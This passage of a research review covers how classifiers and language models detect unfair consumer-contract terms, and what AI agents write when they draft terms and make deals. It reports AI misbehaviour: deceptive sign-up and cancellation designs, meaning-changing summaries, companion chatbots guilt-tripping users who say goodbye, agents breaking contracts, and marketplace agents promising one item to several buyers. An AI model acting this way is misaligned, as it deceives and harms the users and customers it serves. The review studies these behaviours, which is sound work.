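|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| Copied labels | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.619 |
| Translated training contracts (Google Translate) | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| New contracts translated into English (Google Translate) | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| New contracts translated into English (Opus-MT) | 0.676 | 0.662 | 0.575 |
| New contracts translated into English (Joshua, an older system) | 0.538 | 0.535 | 0.509 |

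With Google Translate, the cheapest method did at least as well as paying experts to label contracts in each language, and the improvement in German was statistically significant. Scores were significantly worse in all three languages with the older translator. In German, recall fell to 0.44, so the detector missed more than half of the unfair clauses.

This result may be too optimistic for contracts written from scratch in another language. Galassi and colleagues found that at least 68 of the 150 German, Italian and Polish documents were translated from English, and translating them back probably produces text close to the English the detector was trained on. An agent writing a contract for a German gym might instead start from German law and phrasing. Translation also can't correct for differences in law, because the labels reflect EU rules and not, for example, the German Civil Code's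 rules on payment deadlines.

### Rare categories and neighbouring sentences

Galassi and colleagues found that their detectors missed an especially large share of arbitration and privacy clauses in nearly every test, probably because the training data contained few of them. But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because on the 142-contract corpus CaseLaw-BERT scores 0.96 on unfair jurisdiction clauses (180 examples) and only 0.70 on unfair liability clauses (971 examples).

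Unfair arbitration clauses may be hard to detect because contracts contain many harmless sentences about arbitration, such as those naming the rules or explaining how to begin. Lippi and colleagues' SVMs reached an F1 of 0.82 for arbitration when given only unfair clauses to sort into categories. The F1 was 0.35 when Ruggeri and colleagues used an SVM to pick out unfair arbitration clauses from all other clauses. The corpora differ, but the gap suggests that recognising the topic is easier than telling unfair clauses from harmless ones. The test set is also small. If unfair arbitration clauses were spread evenly across contracts, its 22 contracts would contain about 24 of them, so a few errors would change the score noticeably.

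Other unfair terms depend on two clauses together, like the acceptance-by-use and privacy clauses in DeviantArt's terms. Panarelli and colleagues use this example to explain errors by small prompted models. They contrast it with a sentence from 9GAG that binds users to the privacy policy directly, which a program can judge without reading another clause. A trained classifier that reads single sentences has the same problem as the prompted models, and better training on single sentences won't solve it. The auditor would have to give the classifier neighbouring sentences and label them together.

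Trained detectors can also mistake which party a clause favours. Galassi and colleagues found false alarms on sentences that let users delete their own content or end the contract at any time, because the same wording is usually unfair when it gives those rights to the company. Trained classifiers are more flexible than keyword rules, but Lee and colleagues note that small changes in phrasing misled such classifiers in earlier research.

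### New sectors and changed law

In *Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*, Jablonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (2021) tested how an SVM handles contracts from an unfamiliar kind of business. Of the 142 contracts, they held out all those from one sector, trained the SVM on the rest, and tested it on the held-out contracts.

| Sector tested | Contracts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
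|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21 | 0.689 | 0.739 | 0.713 |
| Games | 18 | 0.629 | 0.849 | 0.723 |
| Health | 24 | 0.685 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Travel | 8 | 0.597 | 0.778 | 0.675 |

The detector still found most of the unfair clauses, but between 31% and 40% of its flags were wrong. It is impossible to tell how much of this error comes from the change of sector without a matching test whose training set includes other contracts from the same sector. Some of the error may come from differences in the contracts' age, because the finance and health contracts were mostly newer.

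Jablonowska and colleagues traced the errors to several causes. One was unusual wording. The detector missed a clause giving the company behind the health app Ava the right to "terminate the license", perhaps because companies more often write about terminating a contract or an account. Another was unfamiliar content. The detector flagged a harmless sentence saying that people who use the app Lady Cycle acknowledge having read the manual, probably because it resembles a clause that makes people accept a contract by using a service. Instructions for using the machines in a gym's contract could cause similar false alarms.

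The detector also flagged a term from the payment company Transferwise that made customers liable for the first €50 of some unauthorised payments. An EU law on payment services caps the customer's liability at that amount, so the clause follows the law and protects the customer from larger losses. But its wording resembles that of clauses companies use to limit their own liability.

The €50 clause also shows why trained classifiers are hard to keep up to date when the law changes. If lawmakers cut the cap to €25, the clause would become unlawful, but the detector's output would stay the same. Even relabelling and retraining might not fix this, because there may be too few examples for the model to learn that the number matters.

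A court ruling could have a much larger effect. If the EU's Court of Justice upheld contract-by-using clauses, all of which CLAUDETTE labels unfair, a detector trained on the old labels would keep flagging them, and its score on the old test set would not change.

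## Asking a language model to judge clauses

A trained classifier learns only what its labels cover, and updating it means relabelling contracts. A prompted model is a general language model that follows written instructions, with no further training for the task. To catch renewal terms, an auditor can describe them in a sentence. If lawmakers cut a €50 liability cap to €25, the auditor can change the number in the instructions. But in published tests, prompted models have usually flagged far too many fair clauses, and small changes in the question have changed their answers.

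### Three prompt designs

Panarelli and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model about CLAUDETTE's nine categories of unfair clause:

- **One prompt for everything.** The prompt defines all nine categories, and the model lists those for which the sentence is unfair.
- **One prompt per category.** The model answers nine yes-or-no questions about each sentence, with one definition at a time. The prompt can also include eight examples of unfair clauses.
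- **A two-stage pipeline.** The model first answers nine questions about the topic of the sentence, with no mention of fairness. If every answer is no, the program labels the sentence fair. For each yes, a second prompt with examples asks whether the sentence is unfair.

Suppose a gym's contract contains the sentence "We may change these rules at any time." The pipeline prompts the model once for each of nine topics, and the model should output "yes" for unilateral change and "no" for the other eight. A tenth prompt then covers fairness. For "Towels are available at the desk," the model should output "no" for all nine topics, so the pipeline should skip the fairness prompt.

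In five of the categories, including unilateral change, every clause is labeled unfair. Panarelli and colleagues left this rule out of the second-stage prompt to avoid biasing the model, so the model had only the examples to guide it. If it judged a moderate unilateral change clause to be fair, that would be scored as a mistake.

### Results for seven models

Panarelli and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, several of them compressed to fit on two ordinary graphics cards. The table gives each model's macro-F1 score. The researchers tried long and short examples, and the last two columns show the better result.

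| Model | One prompt | One per category, no examples | One per category, with examples | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Codestral-22B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Phi3-14B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Nemo-12B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Law-Chat-7B | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

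The pipeline worked best for every model except Law-Chat. Panarelli and colleagues think this is because the models tended to label sentences unfair even when they were unrelated to any of the nine categories, and the topic questions filter these out. This was clearest with Nemo-12B. When given a separate prompt for each category, with examples, it had an average recall of 0.86 but a macro-F1 of only 0.15, so most of its flags must have been wrong. All eight examples in each prompt were unfair clauses, which may have biased it toward answering yes.

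Qwen-32B scored 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best trained classifier on the same contracts. Without the easy "fair" category, the scores were 0.69 and 0.76. Qwen matched the trained models on choice of law and slightly beat them on privacy clauses. It was furthest behind on unilateral termination, where it scored 0.57 against 0.75.

Asking first about a sentence's topic doesn't help when the sentence is harmless but on a relevant topic. For example, the terms of the meditation app Headspace name the association that handles arbitration and the law that governs it. The smaller models often flagged procedural sentences like these as unfair.

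Prompted models are also slow, taking between one and five seconds per sentence, depending mostly on prompt design. Checking all 37,895 sentences in the corpus would take between 10 and 53 hours, compared with about a minute for BERT. A single contract of 200 sentences would take 3 to 17 minutes, which is fine for an occasional check but too slow for an agent that drafts hundreds of contracts a day.

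### A comparison on unequal test sets

Most of the gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models in *Text to Trust* comes from the test data. The fine-tuned BERT has an F1 of 89.2%, while the best of five prompted OpenAI models, o3-mini, has 58.2%.

BERT's precision and recall, both 89.2%, were measured on a sample with about as many unfair clauses as fair ones. According to the paper, the prompted models were given the same test, but their scores exactly fit a set of 942 clauses, of which 103 (10.9%) are unfair. For example, o3-mini's recall of 91.26% is 94 out of 103, and its precision of 42.73% is 94 out of 220.

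A fair comparison needs BERT's error rates on those 942 clauses. When precision equals recall, a detector raises as many false alarms as it misses unfair clauses. On a balanced sample, BERT's false alarm rate is therefore 1 − 0.892, or 10.8%. With 103 unfair clauses and 839 fair ones, this gives:

- unfair clauses found: 0.892 × 103 ≈ 92
- fair clauses flagged: 0.108 × 839 ≈ 91
- precision: 92 / (92 + 91) ≈ 50%
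- F1: 2 × 0.50 × 0.89 / (0.50 + 0.89) ≈ 0.64

| Model | Unfair clauses found (of 103) | Fair clauses flagged (of 839) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (recalculated) | 92 | 91 | 50% | 64% |
| o3-mini | 94 | 126 | 43% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 93 | 170 | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 197 | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 222 | 29% | 44% |
| o1-mini | 95 | 232 | 29% | 44% |

BERT's lead over o3-mini shrinks from 31 points to 6. On a balanced sample, o3-mini would have an F1 of about 88%, almost the same as BERT's. BERT might do better than 64% with a higher threshold, or if it were trained on a realistic mix of clauses instead of a balanced one.

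Another result in *Text to Trust* offers a rough check on the recalculation. BERT flagged 188 of 937 clauses from websites, or 20%, while the recalculated figures predict 183 flags in 942 clauses, or 19%. Nobody labelled the web clauses, so the match may be a coincidence.

All the prompted models found about nine in ten of the unfair clauses. They differed mainly in their false alarms, so better instructions could help most by reducing those.

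### Describing what to look for

Tsai and colleagues studied unfavourable financial terms on shopping websites and tested a short and a detailed prompt on 245 terms. With only a brief definition of an unfavourable term, GPT-4o found 73% of the bad terms but also flagged 59% of the harmless ones. When the prompt described the researchers' categories of unfavourable term, it found 97% of the bad terms and flagged 34% of the harmless ones. However, three of the other four models flagged more harmless terms with the detailed prompt than with the short one.

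Lawyers can also write down the legal rules for the model. In *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas and Matthes (2025) used 891 clauses that lawyers had labelled valid (697), unfair (82) or void (112). Two lawyers grouped the void clauses by the reason they were void and wrote a short guideline for each group. Under one guideline, a general ban on employees assigning their pay claims to someone else is void. The 24 guidelines average 27 words, so they all fit in one prompt.

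Wardas and Matthes tested the model with no legal material, with all 24 guidelines, and with the full text of relevant laws and court rulings. The table gives precision and then recall for void clauses.

| Model | No legal material | Guidelines | Full legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.49 |
| Grok-2 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.49 |
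| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.19 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.98 | Not tested |

With the guidelines, GPT-4o found about 90 of the 112 void clauses, compared with 30 without them. It would probably do worse on new contracts, because the lawyers wrote the guidelines from the same void clauses that the test used, so every void clause had a guideline that fitted it. A new contract could contain clauses that are void for other reasons, and the model might miss these because it was instructed to call a clause void only if the legal material supported it.

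In the full-text condition, Wardas and Matthes supplied exactly the laws and rulings that made each void clause void. This shows what a program that looks up legal sources and adds them to the prompt could achieve with perfect retrieval, though a real one would sometimes fetch the wrong sources. GPT-4o's recall still reached only 0.37. The court rulings average about 3,700 words, and the model had to work out the rule for itself, whereas in the guidelines the lawyers had already done this.

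None of this helped with the "unfair" label, which covers clauses that put one side at a significant disadvantage but are not definitely void. No model had an F1 above 0.27 for these clauses under any condition. This is discouraging for an auditor because many lock-in terms are of this kind. For example, unless national law sets a limit, someone has to judge whether the gym's 90-day renewal deadline is "unreasonably early" under Directive 93/13.

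An auditor could write guidelines for lock-in, such as "Flag any renewal of a year or more if the customer must object more than 30 days before the term ends." Specifying the number of days avoids relying on the model's interpretation of a vague phrase like "unreasonably early."

### Searching for a better prompt

Lee and colleagues automated the writing of prompts. They started by asking Llama-3-8B, a small open model, whether a clause was fair or unfair to the consumer. The program then repeated four steps:

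1. Run the current prompt on 20 labelled clauses and collect the mistakes.
2. Have the model summarise what went wrong and suggest improvements.
3. Have it rewrite the prompt, producing four candidates in each round.
4. Score the candidates on 200 other labelled clauses and choose which prompt to develop next.

The program chose prompts with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that can return to an earlier prompt if a line of rewrites stops improving. Scoring takes most of the computation, so Lee and colleagues also trained a small model to predict which clauses Llama would get right. Building its training data took 15,000 calls to Llama, but each round then needed 88 calls instead of 888. This reduction made up for the initial 15,000 calls after 19 rounds, and the average search ran for 35 rounds.

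| Method | Macro-F1 (fair and unfair) |
|---|---|
| Llama with the starting prompt | 0.53 |
| Search that scored prompts at random | 0.67 |
| Search with predicted scores | 0.73 |
| Search with real scores | 0.74 |
| Trained SVM | 0.78 |
| Trained LEGAL-BERT | 0.85 |

Two-thirds of the improvement remained when the program scored prompts at random, so most of it came from the rewriting. Using a stronger model may help as much as a long search. In *Text to Trust*, o3-mini's counts give a macro-F1 of about 0.75 with an ordinary prompt, though on a different sample of clauses.

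One of the final prompts asks whether a clause might impose unilateral changes or liabilities, or compromise personal information, in a way that favours one party. This closely follows CLAUDETTE's topics and doesn't mention renewal, exit fees or notice. A prompt search scores prompts against the dataset's labels, so an auditor who runs one on CLAUDETTE will probably get a prompt that misses most lock-in terms.

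### Fine-tuning on a few hundred terms

An auditor with some labelled clauses can also train the language model on them. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 244 terms. Its false alarm rate fell from 34.4% to 2.3%, while its recall fell only from 96.6% to 92.1%. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 94.6%.

About half the terms in that test were unfavourable, a much larger share than on real websites. When Tsai and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on 1.9 million terms, it flagged 10,150, or about 0.5%. A false alarm rate of 2.3% would have produced more than 40,000 wrong flags, so the rate on website text must be much lower. But even a rate of 0.25% would mean about 4,800 wrong flags, nearly half the total. The balanced test is therefore little help in estimating how many of the 10,150 flags were right.

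Fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. In *Text to Trust*, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned with one pass through the training clauses had 59% precision and 58% recall on balanced data, only slightly better than random guessing.

### Finding a term in a whole contract

A model that can read a whole contract could find terms that a sentence classifier misses, such as a renewal in one paragraph and its deadline in another. In ContractEval, Liu and colleagues tested part of this ability by giving 19 models complete commercial contracts and asking them to copy out the passages that answered 41 questions, such as how much notice a party must give to stop a renewal. They did not ask the models to judge whether the terms were fair.

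The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 of 0.644. It scored around 0.9 on easy questions, such as which law governs the contract, but close to zero on the notice period for stopping a renewal. In the gym's contract, a member who leaves after month 10 owes either 80 or 560, depending on that period. An answer counted only if it contained the whole labelled passage, so the model may sometimes have found part of the right text without getting credit.

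Liu and colleagues found that some models often missed relevant clauses. Qwen3 8B wrongly answered "no related clause" in 25% of cases, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An auditor should therefore not rely on one model's output to conclude that a contract has no exit right.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Most of the models in these tests are now old or small. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) has the most recent relevant results, from testing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the German employment clauses. Both models reason at length before answering, but they scored lower than the older GPT-4.1, which doesn't and which reached a macro-F1 of 0.60. More reasoning led to lower scores. Wardas attributes the decline to excessive criticism of ambiguous wording, not to poor legal understanding.

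DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had behaved similarly in the 2025 experiment. Without guidelines, it found 91% of the void clauses but accepted only 27% of the valid ones. In ContractEval, turning on reasoning lowered the F1 of Qwen3 14B from 0.47 to 0.39, though the 8B version improved by a point.

Reasoning models may be more useful for fixing clauses than for finding them. In *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026), four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, repaired bad clauses better than GPT-4.1 but were less precise at finding them. GPT-5 changed much more of the text than Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Wardas recommends using separate models to find and repair clauses.

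As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results on how well current frontier models judge whether contract terms are fair. These models may do much better than the ones described here. But excessive flagging has persisted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so an auditor trying a new model should first measure its false alarm rate on clauses that a lawyer considers fair.

### How wording changes the answer

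People answering surveys tend to agree with the statements they read, which researchers call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias on nine tasks with legal texts. In English, he found a bias towards answering "no". When he replaced a neutral choice between two options with a yes-or-no question about the first option, all five models rejected that option more often. GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral version and answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes-or-no version.

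Braun concludes that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but his results for questions beginning "Do you disagree" don't clearly support this. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version. If its answers were consistent, it would also have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase because he compares it with the 1,265 times GPT-4o chose the second option. A simpler reading is that the models moved away from the first option under every wording.

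Unlike the English tasks, which did not involve fairness, the German task asked whether clauses were valid or void. Braun found that the wording had a large effect there, but not in a consistent direction. The table shows how many of the 755 clauses each model judged void.

| Model | "Valid" or "Void"? | Is it valid? | Do you agree that it is valid? | Do you disagree that it is valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
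| Llama-3.1-8B | 311 | 721 | 672 | 642 |
| Mistral-24B | 163 | 522 | 600 | 490 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 342 | 383 | 148 | 270 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 612 | 596 | 424 | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 623 | 472 | 521 | 520 |

These clauses come from AGB-DE, whose 755-clause test set contains 37 void ones. If Braun used that set, at most 6% of the 623 clauses GPT-4o judged void were actually void. The models had to answer in one word and had no legal guidelines, so the results show how they behave with minimal instructions. An auditor can check for this instability by asking both "Is this clause fair?" and "Is this clause unfair?" and having a person review any clause that gets contradictory answers.

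### Answers based on typical contracts

A model may also answer from its knowledge of similar contracts instead of reading the one it was given. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took three real contracts, hid one clause in each from readers, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked the readers to choose from four possible outcomes. Six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers.

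Arbel and Hoffman then tested whether the models' answers depended on the contract text. Given only the contract's title and the dispute, the models were still right 68% of the time. For two of the three contracts, removing the text did not lower accuracy. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, and they describe the models as too obstinate in their predictions.

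A larger test with 119 recent contracts had similar results. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 59.8% when it reversed that rule. (Another model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the split is approximate.) The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All six failed on the same five contracts, so a vote among them would not have caught those errors. Each of the five had a clause that reversed the usual rule.

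A model has less need to guess when judging a clause it can read, such as a 90-day deadline, than when predicting a hidden one. The risk of a wrong guess is greater when the answer depends on something the contract leaves out. If the gym's contract gives members no right to leave early, a model might assume the usual right to cancel and report no problem.

An auditor can test whether a model is relying on the text of a gym contract by asking it whether members can leave early under two versions, one as written and one with an added clause that lets members leave on a month's notice. If the answer is yes for both, the model is probably relying on what gym contracts usually contain.

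## What AI systems write when they draft terms and make deals

Almost all the clauses in the tests so far came from contracts that people wrote. Before running a detector on an agent's text, an auditor should know whether agents write harmful terms at all, and why. Take the 90-day renewal deadline in the gym agent's draft contract. It could have got there in three ways:

- The manager requested it.
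- The agent copied it. The manager asked for "a normal gym contract", and many gym contracts contain such a deadline.
- The agent chose it. The manager asked for fewer cancellations, and the agent added the deadline to achieve that.

The member owes the same money wherever the deadline came from, but the remedy depends on its source. If the manager requested the deadline, the auditor has to persuade the manager. If the agent copied it, a better template may prevent that. If the agent chose it to reduce cancellations, banning it may only lead the agent to add another obstacle, such as an exit fee.

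### Drafted clauses

Individuals and small businesses increasingly use chatbots to write contracts, according to *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026). There is little evidence on how they do it, and most of it comes from laboratory tests.

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh had four small models draft clauses of 22 types. Each prompt targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail, grouped into categories such as incompleteness, ambiguity and legal invalidity. The contracts were between two businesses, a business and a consumer, or a business and a government.

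Three models then scored each clause on nine aspects of drafting, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in court). They ranked one another's assessments without knowing which model had written each one, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. People reviewed about 10% of the clauses, including those with severe scores.

The overall score of a clause is its worst score on any aspect:

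overall score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

Suppose a waiver gets a 1 on eight aspects and a 4 for compliance with consumer law. Its overall score is 4, even though its average of 1.3 looks excellent. This makes sense for contracts, because good grammar doesn't make an unlawful waiver acceptable.

The rule also magnifies scoring errors. If each of the nine aspects had a 3% chance of wrongly getting a 4, and these errors were independent, 24% of sound clauses (1 − 0.97⁹) would get an overall 4. Real errors probably cluster on the same clauses, which would make the effect smaller. Narayanan and Singh leave studies of agreement between raters to future work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

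The table shows the share of clauses with an overall score of 4 or 5.

| Model | Business | Consumer | Government | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.1% | 29.9% | 21.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 22.8% | 31.3% | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.7% | 32.9% | 24.8% | 27.9% |
| All models (4 only) | 22.0% | 27.2% | 19.3% | 22.9% |

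(Only seven clauses got a 5, so leaving them out of the last row makes almost no difference.)

Consumer contracts had the largest share of serious defects. Typical problems were broad disclaimers, weak remedies for the customer and terms letting the company change the service unilaterally. Examples of bad wording include "Provider may modify services at any time" and "User waives all legal claims permanently."

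The 27% figure does not establish how often agents write unfair consumer clauses, because the prompts targeted known failures and everyday requests may produce fewer defects. A high score can also reflect a defect that helps neither party. For example, one model wrote that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", which is useless to both the company and the customer. The 22 types include termination but not renewal, exit fees or exclusivity, so the results provide little evidence about lock-in.

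The paper also reports two different clause totals. The results section gives 8,956, but the conclusion uses 8,869, which is the sum of the counts in the overall risk table. The difference is about 1%, too small to change the overall findings.

Narayanan and Singh found that the models did best on standard, repetitive wording that is common in their training data. This fits the idea that models copy ordinary contracts, including their one-sided parts. But the test didn't compare the models' drafts with human ones, so it can't show whether the gym would do better with a template from the internet.

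### Advice on someone else's draft

An agent that reviews a contract can also do harm by letting a bad term through. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Snell asked GPT-4 Turbo to advise a tenant on 30 provisions of a commercial lease. The prompts differed only in whether the tenant was an individual, a small private corporation, a large public corporation or a nonprofit organisation. The model rated each provision from 0 (accept) to 100 (renegotiate).

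A single answer would have depended partly on chance, so Snell averaged the five most likely answers, weighting each by its probability. For an individual and the provision describing the premises, the model had a 79% chance of answering 25, an 11% chance of 50 and a 7% chance of 75. With the two rarer answers included, the average was 31.7.

The average score was 3.98 points higher for small corporations than for individuals, 3.71 points higher for nonprofits and 2.99 points higher for large corporations. Snell concludes that the model may discriminate against individuals, perhaps because it treats them as having less bargaining power.

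The effect is small and uneven. Most differences were close to zero, and a few large ones raised the averages. On one provision, the small corporation's score was 39.28 points higher than the individual's, which accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.98-point average difference. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. Still, nobody asked it to advise individuals differently, so any bias probably came from its training.

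### Sign-up and cancellation pages

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the code for parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart or a membership cancellation form. In the first study, four models produced 1,080 examples across 15 kinds of component. A second study added 216, for a total of 1,296. The models also had to explain each design, including what makes the component appear and what users can do with it.

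Designers then looked for deceptive designs, which push people into choices that benefit the company at their expense. A design counted only if at least two annotators marked it. In the first study, 55.8% of the components contained at least one, and 30.6% contained two or more. The share was 5.6% for search panels, 81.9% for membership cancellation, 95.8% for membership sign-up and 100% for banners advertising deals.

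Most of the 1,061 deceptive features in the first study don't come close to lock-in or coercion as an auditor would define them, so it doesn't follow that 82% of the cancellation forms trapped the member. For example, 226 features used colour to encourage a click, and 114 left out information such as a privacy policy. The text came closer in 47 cases, where it played on loss or guilt, particularly to discourage people from cancelling. One form warned that promotional pricing "may not be available if you decide to re-join". The gym's button, "Give up my discount for good", works in the same way. The most extreme forms offered only "Pause Membership" and no way to cancel.

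Some prompts in the first study included nine rules about business interests, such as "Maximize sales and revenue" and "Minimize shopping cart abandonment", none of which mentioned deception. Others included seven rules about usability, such as giving clear feedback. The second study tested three more ways to protect users, but with only two models and six kinds of component. The table gives the share of components with a deceptive design, and its last column covers only those two models and six kinds of component.

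| Addition to the prompt | First study | Smaller comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business interests | 68.3% | Not included |
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| "Avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns" | Not included | 48.6% |
| Six rules defining deceptive design | Not included | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values, such as privacy and informed consent | Not included | 38.9% |

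The models produced 189 deceptive components out of 360 without any mention of profit, and the business rules raised that number to 246. If the models would have produced those 189 anyway, the rules account for 57 of the 246, or 23%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up these designs because they are common in training data. But the models used a different mix of tactics from real shops. In an earlier study of 11,000 shopping sites, 91% of the deceptive features relied on social pressure and similar tactics, such as messages about low stock, compared with 14% of those in the models' components. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Chen and colleagues tested single components and found some features only because the models had explained their designs.

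The protective prompts helped less than the business rules hurt, and the differences in the smaller comparison were not statistically significant. With the human-values rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 22 deceptive components to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

### Pressure in conversation

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 chatbot models for six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. They wrote example prompts designed to provoke each kind and used language models to write more, for a total of 660. Three of the 14 models judged all the answers, and human experts checked samples.

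"User retention", one of two categories that sound relevant to an auditor, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. A chatbot that poses as a friend may make someone reluctant to leave, but it doesn't charge them for leaving or take anything away.

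"Sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it, appeared in 79% of the relevant conversations. This could matter more for contracts. If the gym's agent summarised the renewal clause as "You can leave at the end of any year", the member might never learn about the 90-day deadline.

The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so neither rate describes normal use. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Kran and colleagues did not test for shaming people who decline an offer, though they suggest it may be common in models designed to push subscriptions.

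Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, sometimes discourage users from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companion used one of six tactics to prolong the conversation in 37% of its replies. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss.

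In experiments with 3,300 American adults, tactics for delaying a user's exit from an app increased engagement after the user said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

The replies pressure the user to stay, but no contract term backs them. They impose no fee or obligation, and the user can close the app. Outsiders also cannot tell where the tactics come from. The apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so a company may have told its chatbot to resist goodbyes. The underlying model may also have learned clingy farewells from the stories and chats in its training data.

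### Negotiations between agents

Studies of agents that negotiate with each other have mostly measured whether the agents get good deals and keep them.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer and seller agents bargained over the prices of 50 real products. Some buyers went over their user's budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers sold below cost. Other negotiations became repetitive and made no progress. The agents could agree only on a price, so they could not demand exclusivity or an exit fee.

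In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) let agents make much richer agreements. Two agents negotiated a catering supply contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several simulated weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled. The agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the contracts were easy to keep. Telling them not to, or giving them incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

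The agents also rarely included fallback terms unless the prompt asked for them. Without such terms, a supplier can end up bound to a delivery it can't make, which is a kind of lock-in. But Sajja and colleagues measured whether both sides could fulfil the contract and benefit from it, not how hard it was to leave.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a board game in which players need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. On some boards, one player could finish alone while the other depended on a trade, so the stronger player could exploit the weaker one. The researchers recorded points, inequality and broken promises, but did not count threats to withhold a trade. The game's rules, not the agents, set the penalty for failing to deliver what a contract required.

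None of these three studies measured lock-in terms or threats. They matter to an auditor mainly because they show that an agent's signature on a contract is a poor predictor of whether the agent will do what the contract requires.

### False promises in a simulated marketplace

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined promises more directly. They simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents, each buying and selling for a fictional user, and recorded who owned what, which let them check the agents' claims. After 30 simulated days, they made copies of the market. In each copy, one of five models controlled the same 20 agents for another week.

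The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Even so, all five models promised the same item to more than one buyer. In one case, a GPT-5.5 seller with one tablet promised it to two people.

Some of this looks like carelessness, which is not one of the three sources of harm. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so agents had to keep track themselves. Across the five models, agents made 71 attempts to promise an item twice but considered doing so in their recorded reasoning in only 52 cases, so at least 19 attempts happened without any recorded plan. The second buyer is harmed either way, but better record-keeping might solve the problem.

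In another version of the test, the 20 agents were told to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three. They were not asked to break any rules. The number of attempted double promises rose from 71 to 107. The agents also made more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457, so the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 per hundred deals. Most of the increase came from the extra trading, and the rest may mean that agents became less scrupulous under pressure.

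### Running a shop for profit

The clearest examples of agents choosing harmful tactics come from Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, and its score is averaged over five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

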